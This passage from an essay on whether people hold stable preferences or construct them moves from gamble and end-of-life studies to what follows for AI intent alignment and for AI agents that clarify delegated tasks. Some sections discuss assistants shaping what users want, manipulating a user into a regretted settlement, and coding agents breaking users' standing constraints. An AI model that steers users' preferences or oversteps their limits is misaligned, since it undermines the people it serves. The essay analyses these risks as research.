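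Other economists made people lose money for contradicting themselves. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should be willing to pay $6 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for $4. She would lose $2 without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle. Joyce Berg and her colleagues used a procedure of this kind and still observed reversals, as did Marc Knez and Vernon Smith when they let people trade bets in an experimental market. Reversals disappeared in experiments by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) and by James Cox and Grether (1994), which combined a market with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties.

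Because these experiments changed several things at once, they can't show how much each one contributed. But since higher payoffs had failed, the participants probably needed to see the results of their answers and try again. Few ordinary markets give such direct feedback. For example, a shopper with inconsistent preferences among wines doesn't meet a trader who exploits them through repeated trades until she runs out of money.

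The woman also has more than one way to stop losing money. She can price both bets at $4, price both at $6, or decide she prefers the long shot after all, so the losses do not lead her to a particular value.

Research on willingness to pay includes another small test of stakes. People considered two bets, one with an even chance of winning $50 and a better one with an 80 percent chance of winning $150 and a 20 percent chance of losing $10. When they chose which ticket to receive, 89 percent preferred the better bet. When they imagined owning both tickets and had to give one up, only 55 percent kept it. With real payments at a hundredth of the size, the figures were 93 and 58 percent. Real money hardly changed the effect of the wording, but at most $1.50 was at stake. Some people who gave up the better bet may have misread the question and marked the ticket they wanted to keep, since that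 bet was worth more than four times as much on average.

In 2023, Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested far larger stakes in reasoning tasks and found that very large payments increased people's effort much more than their accuracy. They studied reasoning errors rather than tastes, so their result applies only indirectly here. A person who doesn't know how to solve a probability problem may gain little from thinking about it longer. Someone deciding which internship she wants might gain more, because the business students who kept looking for objectives found important ones they had missed.

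### Choices people make once

In an *advance directive*, people record the treatment they want if they become too ill to decide for themselves. It is useful only if it still describes what they want by then. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked people more than once about their preferences for end-of-life treatment. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate how often preferences stayed the same, more than 70 percent of preferences did. Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had steadier preferences than older adults without a serious illness.

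Both familiarity and stakes could explain this difference. A patient with lung disease knows what it is like to be short of breath and has an urgent reason to think about ventilators, while a healthy 75-year-old has to imagine both the illness and the treatment. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* describes a study in which older adults judged whether conditions such as coma or constant uncontrolled pain would be worse than death. For four of the five most severe conditions, between a quarter and a third of those who had judged the condition worse than death changed their minds by the follow-up. *The stability of treatment preferences* points out that much of the evidence on stability comes from hypothetical scenarios like these.

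Auriemma and colleagues also found that refusals of treatment were generally steadier than acceptances. In a US survey described in Physician's Weekly, older adults who would have refused life-prolonging treatment in 2012 mostly gave the same answer in 2018, with 92 percent agreement for a scenario of severe disability and 86 percent for one of severe pain.

Part of the difference in stability between refusals and acceptances may be arithmetical. Suppose 80 of 100 patients want to refuse a treatment, 20 want to accept it, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Then 88 percent of the patients who refuse in the first interview will refuse again in the second, but only 65 percent of those who accept will accept again. Wherever most patients refuse, refusals will look more stable even if both groups are equally sure of what they want.

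In *Default Options in Advance Directives*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly gave 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases one of three advance directives. All three offered the same options, but one had comfort care and the refusal of life support already ticked, another had care aimed at extending life ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. These were real legal documents, and patients could cross out a ticked option and initial another. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), repeated the comparison with 515 patients who had various serious illnesses. The table covers the patients who completed their forms.

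| Option already ticked | Chose comfort care (2013) | Chose comfort care (2020) | Refused a feeding tube (2013) | Refused resuscitation (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% | 54% | 42% |
| Nothing | 61% | 49.5% | 45% | 32% |
| Life-extending care | 43% | 37.5% | 26% | 20% |

Choosing a broad goal also didn't settle which treatments patients wanted. In the first row, 77 percent of patients chose comfort care in 2013 but only 42 percent refused resuscitation, so at least 35 percent chose comfort care without refusing resuscitation. These choices weren't necessarily contradictory, since a patient can want a comfortable death and still want doctors to restart her heart once.

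Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients lack deep-seated preferences about these treatments, because people seldom make such choices and have little opportunity to learn afterwards whether they chose well. They contrast this with the introduction of Medicare's drug insurance, where people knew from experience that they disliked paying bills. The default plan made patients pay the first $250 a year themselves, and most Americans switched to a plan without that charge.

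A nurse had told patients beforehand that chance would decide which type of form they received, so they had less reason to take the ticked option as medical advice, which would have changed their beliefs rather than their values. After they returned the forms, a researcher explained how the three versions differed and let them change their answers. Only two of 95 reconsidered, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues take this as further evidence that the preferences were shallow. It may also mean that patients had come to agree with what they signed, as people in the experiments on blind choice came to like whatever they thought they had chosen.

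The trials are compatible with the steady preferences that Auriemma and colleagues found. In the 2013 trial, 43 percent of patients chose comfort care even when they had to cross out another option, and 23 percent did not choose it even when the researchers had ticked it for them. If the groups were alike and nobody deliberately did the opposite of what was ticked, about 66 percent of patients had a preference that the ticked option would not change. The other 34 percent would choose whichever option was ticked.

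Suppose those 34 percent were so undecided that they tossed a coin each time a researcher asked. Half of them would repeat their first answer by chance, so 83 percent of all patients would give the same answer twice, well above the 70 percent that most studies in the review exceeded. If the researchers used the same form again, the undecided patients might go along with it both times, and then all patients would give the same answer twice. A large minority of patients can therefore lack a preference even when answers are stable across repeated interviews.

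The 34 percent figure is rough because it comes from only 94 completed forms. The same calculation for the larger trial gives 26 percent. Defaults also had a large effect on the choices of Chinese patients with advanced cancer. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, 66 percent of these patients chose life-extending care when it was already ticked, and 37 percent chose it when it was not.

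A patient's answer may also matter less than the seriousness of the illness suggests. In the 2020 trial, the three groups later spent similar amounts of time out of hospital and did not differ in quality of life or where they died. Nearly half the patients never returned a valid form, which would weaken any effect on their care. Still, a patient who suspects that her doctors and family will make the real decision has less reason to think hard about which box to tick.

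### Asking patients more often

A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found much less stability. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

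However, they counted every patient who changed an answer even once, and that number can only rise as researchers ask more often. Suppose every patient has a fixed view and gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. After two interviews, 18 percent will appear to have changed their minds, and after seven, the most in any of the studies, 52 percent will. The share rises by about 7 percentage points per interview, which happens to be the same increase Murali and colleagues report among the 15 better studies.

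Those studies also found no more change when they followed patients for longer. If patients' views had slowly drifted, longer follow-ups should have found more. The correlations in the Dutch panel on general values likewise hardly depended on the time between interviews. Much of the instability may therefore have been temporary, although fifteen very different studies are too few to settle the question.

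Some of the studies linked even temporary changes in preference to patients' health, distress or depression. Three of the four that examined how well patients understood their prognosis also linked the changes to that understanding. A woman who learns that her cancer is incurable and then decides against resuscitation may be applying the same values to new information. But if she changes her mind whenever she feels hopeless, her advance directive will reflect her mood on the day she signed it.

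The review found that patients changed their broad goals of care about as often as their preferences for particular treatments, although the philosophy of basic values implies that general values should be steadier. But a goal in these studies could be a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, which is a trade-off between two values. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 82 frail people with a median age of 84 rated six priorities separately, without having to trade one off against another. They repeated the ratings after 12 and 24 weeks, and most consistently rated five of the six as important, including comfort and independence.

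*Advance care planning*, in which patients think about future treatment and discuss it with doctors and family, ought to help people settle these trade-offs. Auriemma and colleagues found steadier preferences among patients who had taken part, but, as with the traders, planning may attract people whose preferences are already settled. In three randomised trials that Murali and colleagues reviewed, planning sessions had no significant effect on whether patients changed their preferences.

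Some patients have not yet formed a preference about end-of-life care. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that in four studies, between 12 and 42 percent of older patients with several illnesses either wanted no particular life-sustaining treatment or had no preference yet, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them. In one study reviewed by Murali and colleagues, patients who began without a clear idea of where they wanted to die were most likely to give a different answer later, and those who wanted to die at home were least likely.

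## Do people know what they want from a task given to AI?

When people give a task to an AI system, it can raise a question they have never considered. They can then be in a similar position to patients who have no idea where they want to die but still have to give their doctor an answer, though usually with much less at stake. How often this happens matters for a common argument about how to make AI systems safe.

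### Aiming at intentions instead of values

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its principal wants. He later called this intent alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A system can meet this definition and still be wrong about what its principal wants. For example, it might buy a woman apples because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges.

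Aligning an AI with its user's intentions seems easier than aligning it with human values. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd predicts that developers will probably build the first artificial general intelligence to follow instructions, or to do what its user means and check with the user. They would avoid the hard problem of specifying human values precisely and in a stable form. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he still considers this the easier aim but is less optimistic about how easy it is.

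What a person wants from one task is plausibly easier to specify than human values. People disagree about values, and a mistake in writing them down could be hard to undo, whereas a task is much narrower and the person is there to answer questions. But the person may have no preferences about parts of the task until the system asks. If the philosophy of basic values is right, a woman who asks an AI to write to an insurance company could be sure that she cares about honesty and her mother's health, and still have no preference about how angry the letter should sound.

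Herd could reply that an instruction is enough, even if she made it up on the spot. This is often true, but if the system's question helped produce her answer, that answer is not an independent check on whether the system understood her.

Christiano wrote that "What H wants", where H is the person the system works for, is "even more problematic" than the word "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. He also thought an aligned system should decide whether to ask H about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how confident the system is, and how annoying the question would be.

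A missing preference changes that calculation. Suppose a question causes her 1 unit of annoyance and the wrong fruit causes 10. If there is a 70 percent chance that she prefers apples and a 30 percent chance that she prefers oranges, buying apples without asking has an expected annoyance of 3, so the system should ask. Now suppose the chances are 70 percent for apples, 5 percent for oranges, and 25 percent that she has never compared them and would not mind getting either. The expected annoyance of buying apples without asking falls to 0.5, so the system should buy them. A system designed on the assumption that everyone has a preference would treat the two cases alike, because the chance that she prefers apples is 70 percent in both.

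### Three tasks

Few people need help forming a preference about fruit. Suppose instead that the woman gives an AI system three larger tasks: rebooking the train she takes every month to see her sister, writing an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for her mother's treatment, and running a team of AI agents that will spend a day building a program for her work as a software developer. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each task meets the conditions under which Fischhoff would expect her to have an answer already.

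| Condition | Rebooking the usual train | Appealing to the insurer | A day-long software project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | High | Low | High for this kind of work, lower for the decisions that come up |
| Frequency | Monthly, and she experiences the result | Probably once | Many projects, but none quite like this one |
| Stakes | Low | High | Moderate, with some costly mistakes possible |
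| Trade-offs | Price, time and seat | Tone, privacy, speed and the chance of winning | Dozens, many of which nobody can foresee |
| What she probably wants in advance | Nearly everything that matters | To win, without lying | A working program that meets her usual standards |

Her preferences about the train are already settled, like her preference about her morning coffee. She has wanted a seat facing forwards for years, though she may not mention it. She also knows what outcome she wants from the appeal, but she may never have considered whether to reveal her mother's psychiatric history if it would help, or whether to accept half the money now.

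In the software project, she has settled preferences about some choices but perhaps not others. She knows a great deal about programming and would reject some designs at a glance. But by mid-afternoon the agents may have found that they can make the program twice as fast by dropping support for older phones, and she may never have had to weigh speed against the needs of people who use those phones.

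Even a routine task can involve an unfamiliar choice. If there is a strike on the day of her sister's birthday, the system has to choose between a seven-hour coach journey and an expensive hire car, and it can infer little from her twenty previous bookings about which she would prefer.

### Standards that change as people read

Developers of products based on language models have to decide what counts as a good output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers do this. The developers checked a model's attempts to pick out named things, such as companies, from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which they could edit. They marked some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used those marks to choose automatic tests for the rest.

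Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the items were proper nouns. One developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

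Some of this drift may occur even when people already have preferences. The two developers who relaxed their rule probably still preferred a perfect list but had learned how good a list they could expect, which Sher and McKenzie would call a change in beliefs. Eight of the nine were also pleasantly surprised that the tool's suggestions reflected criteria they wanted, much as the business students recognised important objectives they had forgotten to list.

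Another case looks more like a gap. One developer had a rule about hashtags, then noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to reconsider whether the second was acceptable. The original rule didn't settle the question, and the developer may never have had a view on it.

Consistent marks did not always reflect what people believed. One developer twice marked an output as bad to match earlier marks, without believing it was bad. Similarly, in the experiments with unpleasant noises, people kept their later prices in line with a first price that was partly arbitrary.

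Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the changes depended on the outputs the developers happened to see. But the sessions lasted only 45 to 75 minutes, and most developers used a task the researchers supplied. Someone who graded outputs from her own product every week might develop firmer standards.

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), recorded what people wanted from an AI system before and after they saw outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each read three requests to an AI system, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

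The dietitians and teachers already had many criteria before they saw an answer. Dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar in breakfast cereal and worked out safe reductions in calories. After reading some answers, they paid more attention to presentation. They wrote an average of 4.2 criteria each about whether an answer was easy to understand, up from none beforehand.

Szymanski and colleagues asked whether this is drift or "overfitting", meaning that people's standards become too closely tied to the examples in front of them. They found some evidence of overfitting. After reading the answers, experts, lay people and language models all wrote more similar criteria, often about features of those answers. For example, one dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods in response to answers that laid out information differently.

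After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet, the same dietitian also added a criterion that answers should not recommend it. She had probably disapproved of the diet for years and had not thought to mention it. An answer can remind someone of an old preference or give them a new one, and in both cases the criterion appears only after they read the answer.

Everyone working on a given request read the same three answers, so the study can't show how much the new criteria depended on those answers. A better test would give two similar groups different answers, such as bulleted lists for one and paragraphs for the other. If both groups ended up wanting lists, the answers probably brought out a preference people already had. If each group wanted the format it had seen, the answers helped to create the preference.

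People also revise what they want when they design something for themselves. In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people aged 20 to 27 to design one interface for planning a trip and another for moving to a new city. They could use a chatbot, a tool that turned descriptions into working mock-ups, a notepad and a drawing canvas. All 12 started with a basic request and modified it once they saw a result. One said, "after I see something, I might have different ideas."

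The task encouraged this, because the researchers had asked participants to create and refine a design, so we can learn little from it about someone who just wants a train ticket. Participants may also have had some of the later requirements in mind from the start without stating them. One participant who asked for a way to bookmark posts assumed it would include a way to delete them, explaining that anyone who can add something must be able to remove it.

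### Training a model on users who don't know yet

An assistant that asks "What tone would you like?" is little help to someone who can't say. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, trained language models to help such users by showing them possibilities. They describe a user's intent at turn *t* of a conversation as a set of requirements, Iₜ, which grows according to a rule:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {I′ ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, I′) = 1}

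Here R(Iₜ) is the set of refinements the user has not yet formed but could adopt, and rₜ is the assistant's response. The function φ equals 1 when the response asks directly about a refinement or shows an example that satisfies it. Any refinement for which φ equals 1 becomes part of the user's intent.

Suppose a user wants a poem about an animal, and the assistant writes one about a dog. She then realises that she wants the animal to be a pet. She might next narrow this to a cat, but she can't ask for one until something brings up cats. If the assistant asks before then what type of pet she would like, she won't know.

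No real conversation records a person's intent like this, so Kim and colleagues trained the models on simulated users. They had a language model list the features of existing stories, articles and drawings, then generalize these features in several steps and arrange them in a tree, with broad wishes such as "an animal" above narrow ones such as "a tabby cat". A second language model played the user, who could at first express only a few of the broad wishes.

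The assistant earned one point for each new wish that the user discovered, and lost up to one point for a long response. The researchers used these scores to train two fairly small models, versions of Llama and Qwen with about eight billion parameters each. In tests with new simulated users, the best Qwen model scored 45.2 percent for discovery in creative writing. The same model without the training scored 39.0 percent when the researchers simply told it to help users work out what they wanted. (The score leaves out wishes that every model uncovered and wishes that none did, so it isn't a percentage of the whole tree.)

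The gains varied. In technical writing, the best Llama model scored 49.0 percent after training, compared with 49.1 percent before. Telling the original Llama to help users discover their wishes lowered its score on drawing tasks from 45.6 to 40.0 percent, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This is some evidence for showing people options, but it depends on a rule that the researchers built into the simulation.

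The simulated users don't form new preferences during the conversation. In one test, a user asked for a story about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the chief executive, but was vague about the setting. The trained assistant offered three versions, and the user realised they wanted a cyberpunk setting with stolen technology. But the researchers had built each user's tree of wishes from an existing work before the conversation began. If a Victorian setting wasn't in the tree, the user could not have come to prefer it, however good the assistant's Victorian version was.

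Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model "discovery rather than construction", and that a real user with no initial direction would give the assistant more influence over what that user comes to want. The researchers set their simulated user's preferences in advance, and the assistant tries to uncover them. The simulated user therefore resembles Simonson with his pillow, in that the disposition exists before the thing that reveals it.

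This limits what the training can teach, because an assistant that can't steer a simulated user towards a wish outside the tree never learns to avoid doing so. A real user might have no leaning towards cats or dogs and settle on whichever she sees first. If the assistant earned a point for each wish she adopted, it would score as well for creating a preference as for finding one she already had.

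Kim and colleagues also tested the approach on 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the model that had only received instructions to help. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84 and 80 percent is one person. People who used the trained assistant also took less time.

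The researchers read all 75 conversations for cases where people abandoned a wish they had already expressed, and found a genuine reversal in only four. This supports the assumption that people keep the wishes they arrive at. It doesn't show that they had those wishes to begin with, because someone who adopts the assistant's first suggestion and sticks to it never reverses. Some participants felt that the assistant had anticipated their thoughts, but that feeling may be mistaken, since people in the choice blindness experiment gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected.

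### How developers direct coding agents

Records of real work avoid some of these problems because the people in them want a result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with AI coding agents. One agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts.

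A language model also sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent's work in detail but keeps the same goal. Users who changed their goal partway through accounted for 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0 percent of the others.

This is the best evidence here that people who delegate work often know what they want. Still, a developer can have a stable goal and form many specific preferences while working toward it. She may want a login page throughout the session, but decide how its error messages should sound only after reading one that annoys her. The classification would record her as a nitpicker with a stable goal. Each session received only one label, so some nitpickers may also have changed their goals.

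*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, cites research finding that developers rarely specify everything at the start and often change direction when they see what the agent produces. This account emphasises change more than the previous one, but both can be right if people usually keep their goals and revise the details.

That analysis distinguishes instructions, which are what developers explicitly ask for, from intentions, which are what they actually want. It identifies failures by finding where a developer corrected the agent or objected. A correction is good evidence of what she wants at that moment, but weaker evidence of what she wanted an hour earlier. Two corrections can look alike in a log even though one expresses an old preference and the other a new one. A developer who tells an agent to use spaces instead of tabs has probably preferred spaces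 for years, while one who says that a chart the agent invented should be less colourful may have just decided.

People who volunteer to share their coding sessions may also be unusually experienced, and most of their exchanges were short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, and 99.9 percent of turns were shorter than 55 minutes. Someone who sees a result every 20 seconds can correct small things as they appear. If agents work all day without showing the user anything, an early choice may affect everything they build afterwards.

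Long projects don't necessarily require many preferences, though. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an extended project in which AI agents tried to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Only 11 of the 162 messages from the person in charge, or 7 percent, set goals. Every large improvement followed a question that made the agents look somewhere new or challenged a limit they had claimed, and none followed a message that gave them information they lacked.

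In this project, faster was better, and the agents could measure speed themselves. The person needed persistence more than detailed preferences. Even so, the agents asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current result. To answer those, the person had to decide how much more work a further gain was worth, which a speed test can't determine. A single project also can't show how often people have such a clear goal. For example, an agent studying why a town's bus service is unpopular has no comparable number to improve.

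### Asking questions that may have no answer

If people have preferences that they haven't stated, agents should ask more and better questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

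The simulated users were also too ready to answer. In 78 percent of their replies, they added details that were not in the task, and in 9 percent they contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year a request referred to. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time. These users were language models, so they are poor evidence of how often people invent answers. The example does show that asking about a detail nobody had settled can produce a firm but mistaken instruction.

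The timing of questions matters too. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents built software for clients who had given incomplete requirements. Both models compared did better when they asked all their questions before coding than when they could also ask during the work, possibly because new information kept disrupting what they had already understood and decided.

The benchmark scored how accurately the agents learned the requirements, which assumes that there were correct answers to learn. A client with settled requirements can answer equally well at any time. But if a person forms a view only when she sees a draft, and the agent presses her for a complete specification at the start, she will probably give it something arbitrary.

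An agent therefore needs some idea of why a detail is missing. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three possibilities. The user may not mind how the system settles the detail, may have an answer she hasn't conveyed, or may care but not have formed an answer yet. The table applies these possibilities to the appeal to the insurer.

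| Her position | Example | What the system can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind | The font of the letter | Choose a sensible default | It wastes her time with questions |
| She has an unstated answer | She doesn't want her brother to find out | Ask, or state its understanding and let her correct it | It guesses wrongly, and she doesn't notice |
| She cares but has no preference yet | Whether to accept half the money | Show her different options and explain what follows from each | The options it shows decide what she wants |

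Ram and colleagues found that designers mostly matched their methods to these positions in this way. But they classified systems by what the designers assumed about users, because they couldn't tell from a paper what a system's users were thinking. They also limited the review to open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, so their results can't show how often real users lack a preference, especially in routine tasks.

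The same follow-up question could suit someone in any of the three positions, and the agent may not be able to tell from her answer which one she is in. If she says "accept half", she may have decided last week or only when asked. The agent could ask whether she has thought about it before. As with the people who compared gambles, it would help if she could say that she doesn't know and if the agent then did something useful with that answer.

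### Offering options without deciding for her

Offering options suits an undecided user, but it gives the system a lot of influence. When a user selects from a system's suggestions, Ram and colleagues write, "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." They also warn that people who repeatedly accept suggestions may come to believe the ideas were their own. A system could reduce this risk by recording which parts of a plan came from the user and which from the system, but few of the systems they reviewed did so.

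The assistant could also help by waiting to show the woman options for the appeal until she has said all she can unaided, as with the business students' lists of objectives. Those options should differ in ways that matter. Three polite letters with different opening sentences would not help her decide how confrontational to be.

Almost none of the systems in the review distinguished a passing thought from a firm decision. This matters more when an agent works for a long time without supervision. If the woman says at nine o'clock that the program should perhaps have a dark background, and the agent builds every screen around that remark, the background will be hard to change by evening. The agent could instead treat the remark as provisional and design the screens so that she can easily change the background later.

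Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw a much broader conclusion from evidence that people construct preferences. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so alignment should govern that influence as well as satisfy people's current preferences. They describe a person's interaction with a system as a process:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

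Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b her beliefs, a the system's action, and m the way the system presents information and options. In the formula, both the action and the presentation affect what she will want and believe next. Unlike the simulated users in DiscoverLLM, she can form preferences that she did not have at the start, even latently.

Kanwal and Tran would let a system act only within certain limits. One is that the person should not be too dissatisfied with the outcome, judged by the preferences she has at the end. This would rule out an assistant that talks the woman into a settlement she soon regrets. But the assistant helped form the preferences she uses to judge the settlement. If it persuades her that half the money was all she ever wanted, she may be perfectly satisfied, and this limit would not rule the assistant out.

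They acknowledge that this limit is insufficient and propose others, including restrictions on manipulation and on setting a person's immediate wants against her lasting values. Someone still has to decide how much influence is too much, and the system can only infer her preferences from what she says and does. They also discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference she might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed the rule would often do nothing.

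The proposal seems most useful for assistants that people consult for years about money, health or relationships, and less useful for tasks like rebooking a train. Even Kanwal and Tran think people's abstract values are relatively persistent, and a system that can work from them may not need to ask about, or influence, every specific preference.

### Standing wishes and decisions that can wait

People often have general wishes about how others should act on their behalf. The woman may want her assistant never to lie, never to spend more than $100 without asking, and never to delete anything it can't restore. She can hold these wishes without having imagined the cases they will cover. If an agent finds an unfamiliar folder partway through the software project, it can know not to erase the folder without knowing what she thinks of it.

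Such wishes rule out some actions however the person settles the remaining questions, much as the woman preferred one river plan to another at every weight she accepted. Developers clearly hold some constraints of this kind, because *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* lists violations of them as one of the main types of failure. Those violations were more common when developers ran agents from a command line, where the damage sometimes extended beyond the project.

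Agents can also respond to a user's standing request to be consulted. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked users something in 78 percent of cases when the users had asked to review an action first, mostly to confirm, and in 16 percent when the users had asked them to go ahead. A user can give such an instruction without having a preference about the action itself, because she only needs a preference about who should decide.

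None of these studies measured how many unforeseen decisions standing wishes can settle. Standing wishes can also conflict. An agent told "never send anything without my approval" and "never miss a deadline" can't obey both if the appeal is due at midnight and she is asleep. And people who say "never" don't always mean it, as Baron and Leshner found when they asked about harm to the environment. She might be delighted if an agent deleted ten thousand duplicate photographs, even though she had told it never to delete anything permanently.

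Sometimes the system can leave a question open. Ram and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's observation that people commit to a goal without settling every detail of how to reach it, and fill in the rest as they go. A system can do the same for them by putting off choices that would be hard to reverse and doing the work that doesn't depend on them. Waiting causes problems when other work depends on the answer, as it may with the older phones. But the assistant can write most of the appeal without knowing whether the woman would accept half the money, and it needs to ask her only if the insurer offers that.
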